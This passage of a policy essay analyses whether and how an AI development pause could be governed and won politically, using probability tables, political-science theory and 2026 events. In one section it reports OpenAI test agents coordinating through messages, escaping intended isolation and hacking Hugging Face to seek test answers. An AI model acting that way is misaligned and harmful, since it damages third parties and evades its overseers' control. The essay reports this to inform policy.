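If the rules had enough loopholes, compliance would be voluntary in practice, so cautious developers would stop and reckless ones would get ahead. If the rules limited large training runs but not chips or methods, a compute overhang would build up. The public might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm and refuse to support another pause when it was needed.

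Karnofsky thought a hypothetical American law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably do good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no foreign participation. But he thought an executive order with patchy enforcement would do harm if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

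Both pauses leave chips and algorithms unrestricted, and they differ mainly in how long people expect them to last. Karnofsky hoped the law would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. An order that everyone expects to lapse doesn't show that, and it gives companies a reason to stockpile chips. Corruption could give the law the same problems, because a company that sees its rival buy an exemption will stop expecting the rules to hold.

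### Antra's bet

Antra described the dispute as a bet. Suppose, optimistically, that an AI incident leads to good regulation with a 50% chance, and otherwise to bad regulation that permanently damages the prospects for alignment. Antra thought that only someone who was very pessimistic about the alternative or had strange values would take this bet.

How pessimistic would they have to be? Let *p* be the chance that regulation turns out well. Measured against having no regulation, it is worth the risk if:

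*p* × (gain from good regulation) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from bad regulation)

If regulation is as likely to be good as bad, it is worth having when the gain from good regulation exceeds the harm from bad regulation. Both depend on how dangerous AI development would be without regulation. If it would be fairly safe, good regulation could help only a little and bad regulation could do a lot of harm. If it would be very dangerous, the opposite is true.

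Suppose that good regulation would halve the risk of catastrophe, and that bad regulation would destroy a quarter of the chance of avoiding one.

| Risk with no regulation | With good regulation | With bad regulation | Average at even odds | *p* needed to justify regulating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 32.5% | 19% | 82% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 25% |

Taking the bet nearly doubles the risk with the safer baseline, but cuts it by ten percentage points with the more dangerous one. Under these assumptions, the bet is worth taking at even odds whenever the unregulated risk is above one in three. In 2023 Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at anywhere from 10% to 90%. Someone who thought every figure in that range equally likely would average 50%, and so should take the bet.

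Antra considers 50% generous because so many things have to go right. If a pause needs five independent successes, such as a sound law and a complete count of chips, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. A commenter objected that the successes would tend to occur together, since a world serious enough to pass a good law would also search harder for hidden chips. If they always occurred together, the chance of all five would be 80%. In the table, either figure is high enough to justify regulating, but only when the baseline is dangerous.

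### How bad is bad regulation?

The assumed harm from bad regulation matters as much as the baseline risk of catastrophe. If bad regulation removed only a twentieth of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, regulating at a 10% baseline risk would be just justified when regulation was equally likely to be good or bad.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She expects that badly aimed rules would mostly slow AI more than anyone intended. The writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would end the investment boom behind AI and that the boom would be hard to restart. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people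 won't forget about something so valuable.

Carlsmith's figures help to test Grace's claim. He puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If a corrupt body prolongs a pause by ten needless years, and safe superintelligence would have ended both dangers, the delay adds about one percentage point to the existential risk, but about 7% of the people now alive die during it. Grace's claim is therefore strongest for someone who cares mainly about future generations, because the delay could do great harm to people alive now.

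Her argument also applies only to rules that slow everyone down. It doesn't address antra's fear of rules that stop careful developers and let secret ones continue, or tyranny, which Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) treated as an existential risk. Carlsmith shares some of that concern, but thinks a domestic regulator that can only tell companies to stop or go is much less dangerous than a single national or international AI project. He adds that unrestrained AI development can also concentrate power. If he is right, a body with a narrow mandate would do less damage if captured than one with a broad mandate.

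### What the alternative would look like

Antra expects regulation even without a pause body, though the comparison so far has assumed there would be none. Antra thinks there will be more incidents, companies will react badly, and regulation will follow because people will use it to fight for power. If so, refusing to design a pause body doesn't avoid antra's bet and may lower the chance of good regulation.

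Governments can already stop AI crudely, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used a letter about exports to stop two of Anthropic's models. Without a pause body, officials would still have that power and could keep using it without a published standard or an end date. But a permanent body with authority over every large training run could do much more damage in the wrong hands than such a letter. The June order is a better argument for limiting governments' existing powers than for giving them new ones.

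If governments don't act, company heads will decide whether to pause. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made in September. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that a company can pause on its own terms, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. So a pause could happen without a pause body, but the company's executives would decide what counted as pausing and when to resume, and the public couldn't remove them. Landemore wants a citizens' assembly to make those decisions.

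Antra says the real alternative to a committee is competition rather than Amodei. In that competition, the people and institutions that work best with AI gain power from those that don't. But antra's hopeful scenario depends heavily on the companies. In it, Anthropic or OpenAI releases models benevolent enough to enter politics, perhaps with the company as their public face, and the models gather enough power to improve the government's decisions. An executive who wanted power for himself could corrupt that plan by changing how the company trained the models, whereas voters can at least elect a legislature that will repeal a bad law.

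### Would a plan written in advance fare better?

Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is meant to be such a plan. *Radical Optionality* also argues for starting early, because governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI. Antra's interviewer settled on a compromise in which experts would draft laws now for several likely emergencies, and legislators would pass whichever law fitted. Some of those laws might include a pause.

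But preparation also helps people who want more power. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it included some surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Publishing a draft law early offers more protection, because critics can challenge it before people are frightened. In a crisis, journalists can then compare the bill with the published draft and ask who added any exemptions.

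Carlsmith favors preparing the means to slow AI down without committing to use them, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks people who oppose any restraint have to face the scenarios in which humanity would die without it. Hanson's worry about agencies that keep expanding also applies to a pause body, because an organization that exists to stop AI may look for reasons to do so.

### Where values and evidence come in

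People who agree on every probability could still disagree about the bet. Hanson told a reader that he sees high value in a successful AI civilisation, even one without humans. Antra values futures in which life and many kinds of minds survive, even if humans have lost control, and calls refusing to protect such futures "morally abhorrent". A commenter on antra's conversation found this unacceptable. He didn't know whether AIs were sentient or had good values, and he expected people to die soon after losing control.

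Suppose both sides agree that, without regulation, there is a 40% chance that people stay in control, a 40% chance that AIs take over and life flourishes anyway, and a 20% chance that almost everything is destroyed. Someone who counts any loss of control as a catastrophe puts the risk without regulation at 60% and, on the table's assumptions, should accept regulation that has an even chance of being good. Someone who counts only the destruction as a catastrophe puts the risk at 20% and should reject the same regulation, because it would raise the risk to 25%.

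Evidence could narrow even this disagreement. If researchers learned that the AIs likely to take over would have no experiences, antra would have much less reason to value a future that belonged to those AIs.

Other disagreements are about facts. One commenter thought the value of a pause depended on whether alignment methods that work on one model also work on the next. If they do, researchers can use a pause to improve them before anyone builds something more capable. If they don't, a pause offers little beyond delay. Another commenter would still want the delay, since ten more years for eight billion people is 80 billion years of life. Even without a pause, researchers could partly test whether methods carry over by developing them using only an old model, then checking whether they stop newer agents from behaving as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

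A serious attempt to count the world's AI chips would test antra's claim that a huge amount of computing power is already untracked. If inspectors couldn't find 10% of the chips, a secret project that got hold of them might catch up in about two years instead of four, and the case against a pause would be much stronger. The best evidence about *p* may come from how governments use smaller powers before they have the power to pause. If an agency used Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay the president's critics, supporters of a full pause should expect worse from a body that could stop those critics altogether.

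## Why might political will for a pause grow, and what works against it?

Nobody will set up a pause body unless governments want a pause enough to pass a law or sign a treaty. At the end of 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government does. But opinion can change quickly. During the year, the heads of leading AI companies joined academics and campaigners in saying they support a slowdown. Political scientists have explained similar shifts in other fields, where much less money was at stake.

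### How political will builds

John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that governments act when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the political mood is favourable, at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows often open without warning and soon close. Hardly anyone can design a good law in a few weeks, so the solution adopted is usually one that specialists prepared years earlier.

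In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how disasters open these windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or could do worse, and reaches the public and officials at about the same time. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes did far more damage than earthquakes but changed policy less, because no organised group had hurricane reforms ready, while engineers and seismologists had reforms ready for earthquakes.

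The economist Timur Kuran explained why opinion can seem to change overnight. People hide unpopular views to protect their jobs or friendships, so each of them underestimates how many others agree. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in eastern Europe, he imagined ten people who would each protest once enough others had. Put AI researchers in their place, and suppose each would sign a letter once this many colleagues had signed:

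0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

Suppose one researcher signs the letter, but no one else will sign until it has at least two names. The letter stops at one signature. If one of the researchers waiting for two names becomes slightly more worried and will sign after one, the second signature brings in a third researcher, then a fourth, until nine have signed. A newspaper would report a revolt, even though only one researcher's view had changed, and only slightly.

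### The events of 2026

Axios dates the start of the shift to April in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Date | Event | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit hidden software flaws | A visible danger |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option to pause | A leading company's support |
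| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face | An incident |
| 28 July | 1,134 AI company employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Insiders speaking together |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman and Musk respond favourably | Support from rival company heads |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Government action without a law |
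| 3 November | Voters turn against data centres in local ballots | Voters' own grievances |
| 23 November | The UN secretary-general asks for global rules within a year | A deadline |

Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The company thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

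That offer was conditional, and Anthropic thought the conditions would be hard to meet because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Still, the Straits Times ran the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Anyone who followed the year through headlines would have overestimated support for an immediate stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards relaxed. It meant to keep the models off the internet and have most of the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) work alone. But agents running mainly on an unreleased research model left messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*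 (2026).

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's marking software would have accepted, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). One OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know the full extent of the behaviour. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company realised its agents were responsible.

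OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model, and delayed its main reinforcement-learning runs, so the incident caused a pause of sorts at one company.

This was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, since it was sudden and new and everyone learned of it at once. It was an odd one, though, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that was a forecast, not damage voters had seen or paid for.

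The incident had most effect on people who already followed AI closely. Amodei said that it and the speed of recent progress had convinced him to call for a slower pace. Axios reported that Altman, until then a leading accelerationist, had felt a security breach "viscerally" for the first time. But the incident seems to have strengthened a movement that was already under way. Anthropic had published its report nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and a letter with 1,134 names on its first day probably took longer than a week to organise.

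### Did insiders change their minds or just speak up?

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to criticise their employers. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", as The Hill reported. Two years later, about 1,130 people signed in a day. Kuran would say that many of the new signers had been worried all along but were waiting for others to speak up.

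Conditions for a pause were better in 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed an open letter from AI staff, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's, 1.9% of those at Google's AI operations and hardly anyone at Musk's company.

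More people signed where signing was safest, as Kuran's theory predicts. But people who worry about AI are also more likely to work at Anthropic, and some employees may have signed to please the chief executive after he did. Kuran's theory also covers that last possibility, because people can exaggerate a view in public as easily as they can hide one. Comparing the signatures with anonymous surveys of the same staff before and after July would help distinguish these explanations.

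The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. One OpenAI employee who signed opposed stopping at all, while another thought the world might soon want "an indefinite ban". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter opened by calling a good future "not guaranteed" when experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation range from 2% to more than 90%. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but thought fewer people would have signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that AI researchers want governments to prepare for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that they want a pause.

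The companies may also have had a more practical reason to back it. Fortune (2026) reports that by July the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules. A company that expects more surprise orders could benefit from an agreed procedure.

### What the public thinks

Polls show broad support for caution. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 US adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Keeping the rules drew 80% support, and faster development drew 9%. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 US adults, and 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until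 it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

Neither question was about a pause on today's frontier models. The poll Austin cites comes closer, with 63% in favour of pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. But it combines two measures, so people who object to a nearby data centre and have no opinion about training runs may well have said yes. The phrase "until safeguards were in place" also makes the pause sound short and sensible.

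Support for a pause falls when a poll question also mentions the other side. In 2023 YouGov told Americans that technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and between 58% and 61% supported one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a more balanced version of the question to about 2,400 people, and 51% supported a pause. A real campaign against a pause would probably lower support further.

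People can also support a policy without letting it decide their vote. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In 2025, at most about 1% of Americans gave an answer about advancing technology. Suppose 63% of voters favour a pause and one in 50 of them would change their vote over it, while 20% oppose it and one in ten of them would change theirs because their job or savings depend on AI. A politician who backs the pause would then gain the votes of about 1.3% of the electorate and lose those of 2%, even though supporters outnumber opponents by three to one.

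Voters act on AI when it affects their bills. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that on 3 November voters in ten states faced 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity prices, water use and air pollution. Local campaigners had presumably pushed for votes where they expected to do well.

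These voters could give a pause movement the numbers it lacks. Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right had already signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But voters who want lower electricity bills may be satisfied when a data centre moves to the next county, where the company can train the same model. A politician who needs both these voters and the pause movement may offer a moratorium on construction because it is popular, whether or not it makes AI safer.

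### What governments did with the pressure

By September, people had recognised a problem and specialists had drafted several solutions, from MIRI's treaty to Amodei's plan, but the third element in Kingdon's model of policy change, favourable politics, was missing. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) early that month called on companies to agree immediately on limits that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than government.

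On 29 September President Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they are to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws.

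Kingdon warned that a policy window can close because people think they have dealt with the problem. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Campaigners can cite the accord as a promise that didn't work if the next incident is serious, but if it is minor, officials can say the accord is working and no law is needed.

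US diplomacy with China on AI has been unsteady. In June Trump said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing. By 2 October he was rejecting calls to cooperate, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline for AI incidents needs less trust than a pause, because neither country wants a runaway system to start a war by accident. It would also give officials practice in telling each other about failures, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model.

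On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't force them to do it, but the deadline is still useful to people with draft treaties, because diplomats will be looking for text to work from.

### Money, jobs and share sales

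Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on investors' hopes for AI, according to Axios. If a pause made those shares fall by a quarter, the whole market would lose 10% even if no other share moved. Many people with pensions would notice the loss within a day, but they would never notice a catastrophe that the pause had prevented.

AI's effects on employment could create both support for a pause and opposition to it. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. It also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (both figures are from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The construction workers know that a pause would threaten their jobs. People who have lost jobs to AI have less reason to organise for one, because a pause on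 frontier development would leave existing models in use.

AI companies' share sales would add to the resistance to a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion days before its June report. By September, its leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion and included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A pause that took a tenth off a $2 trillion valuation would cost shareholders $200 billion. Once the public can buy the shares, voters will bear part of that loss through their pension funds and savings.

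Altman seems to see the problem. He said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, Basu notes, and those investors also expect a return.

### China and the president

American officials and executives have argued for years that slowing down would give China the lead. The argument is politically useful even against a mutual pause, because mentioning China is easier than explaining how a pause would be verified. The Council on Foreign Relations fairly described Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

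Trump's language has changed more than his policy. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as America stayed well ahead of China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He can veto any bill, so unless he changes his mind, an American law imposing a pause is unlikely before 2029.

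Within a few months, and without any new law, Mythos led an administration that disliked AI regulation to decide who could use a model. A president who acts by instinct could order a halt after a frightening briefing, but he could cancel it just as quickly.

### Attention fades

Anthony Downs described the usual course of public alarm in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). People discover a problem and want it solved, then learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and gradually lose interest. Interest in the March 2023 letter calling for an AI pause faded in the same way, and no pause followed.

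New incidents can renew attention. While Congress was working on the Oil Pollution Act, a tanker spilled oil off California in February 1990 and another caught fire off Texas in June. AI incidents are far more frequent. Basu described the months before the accord as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. But people can get used to incidents. If agents break out of a test every few weeks and nobody is hurt, the twentieth report may worry voters less than the first, even if the agents are more capable by then.

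### Is it too late to stop?

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, accepts that a narrow, verified slowdown at the frontier would be reasonable, but thinks rivalry between states has already made it impossible. He argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that governments won't restrain a technology they associate with survival. Nuclear inspectors could look for rare materials and large plants, but AI depends on chips, data and talent spread around the world. Within a year of America restricting chip sales to China, the Chinese firm SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone.

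If enough officials believe this, it will come true, because they won't spend political capital on a cause they think is lost. But the evidence doesn't fully support it. The Huawei phone showed that export controls leak, but not that a country can easily make the tens of thousands of much larger chips that a frontier training run needs. Only a few companies make those. Amir also cites the June order against Anthropic, but that order took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, so one government clearly had some leverage.

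Amir prefers rules that benefit a country even if its rivals don't follow them, such as requiring human approval for any use of lethal force and setting up direct lines between governments for crises. The crisis lines fit that description well, but a general who believes that machines win by deciding faster has a reason to remove the human. The approval rule would then need verification, and Amir objects to a pause because it would need verification too.

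His argument gets stronger with time. As long as frontier training takes a large data centre full of chips from a handful of suppliers, governments have something to control. If better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, governments will have less to control, so the same political will could achieve much less in 2032 than in 2027.

### Building before the shock

On present evidence, an incident that hurts many people is the most likely source of enough political will for a pause. Legislators would then act quickly and have little patience for limits on the powers of the body that controls the pause.

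The US Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and gave it a year to replace the private guards at more than 400 airports. The agency hired tens of thousands of screeners and met the deadline, but the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to $741 million. A pause body set up as quickly would hire its experts from the AI companies, because nobody else has them, and would have no time to check them for conflicts of interest.

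Congress moved more slowly after the banking panic of 1907. A 1908 law let banks issue emergency currency until 1914 and created a commission to study permanent reform, and Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. When war broke out in August 1914, the new central bank hadn't opened yet, and the emergency currency, which Congress had extended for a year, helped the banks through. Lawmakers could handle a pause the same way, by granting a narrow power to stop training for a few months while a commission designs the permanent body.

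The extra time also gave bankers a chance to influence the plan. In 1910 a senator and several leading bankers met secretly on an island off Georgia and drafted a plan for the new bank. But opponents had three years to attack it, and the final law put a board appointed by the president above the bankers. AI companies would also use a long preparation period to write the rules in their favour, but their critics would at least have time to read the draft.

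Politicians get little credit for preparing. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. The AI employees' letter is unusual in asking for preparation. It also suggests a way around the lack of political credit, because people who disagree about whether to pause can agree to pay for the means of pausing.

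Some of this work is quick and some is not:

- Draft laws, including the limits on the body's powers, could be ready within months.
- A register of AI chips needs no new technology, but each month of delay adds more chips for inspectors to trace.
- Inspectors need a year or two of training. They could practise at companies that volunteer, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic.
- Methods for checking what chips are doing might take five years of serious research, by the estimate of Harack and colleagues.

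Suppose a shock large enough to force a law has a 30% chance of occurring in any year. Work that takes one year then has a 70% chance of being ready before the shock, compared with 49% for two-year work and 17% for five-year research. The 30% is a guess, but with any similar figure, governments should start everything now and expect to face the first crisis without the work that takes longest. The draft laws should therefore rely on chip counts, interviews and observers, and allow better methods to be added later.

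The countries that signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles trained inspectors quickly. The United States set up an inspection agency within six weeks of signing and rehearsed before the treaty took effect, and its teams were working in the Soviet Union less than seven months after the signing. But they were counting missiles, which is easier than judging code, and many already spoke Russian and knew the weapons. A pause body would need people who can read training code and don't expect to work for the company that wrote it. Governments could start hiring them for their own testing offices now.

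Limits on the body's power are also easier to agree on before a shock. Neither American party knows then whether it will hold the presidency when the power to stop AI development is first used, so both have a reason to want review by a judge, an expiry date and a ban on singling out one company. After a shock, the party in office has less reason to accept these limits because it knows it will hold the power.
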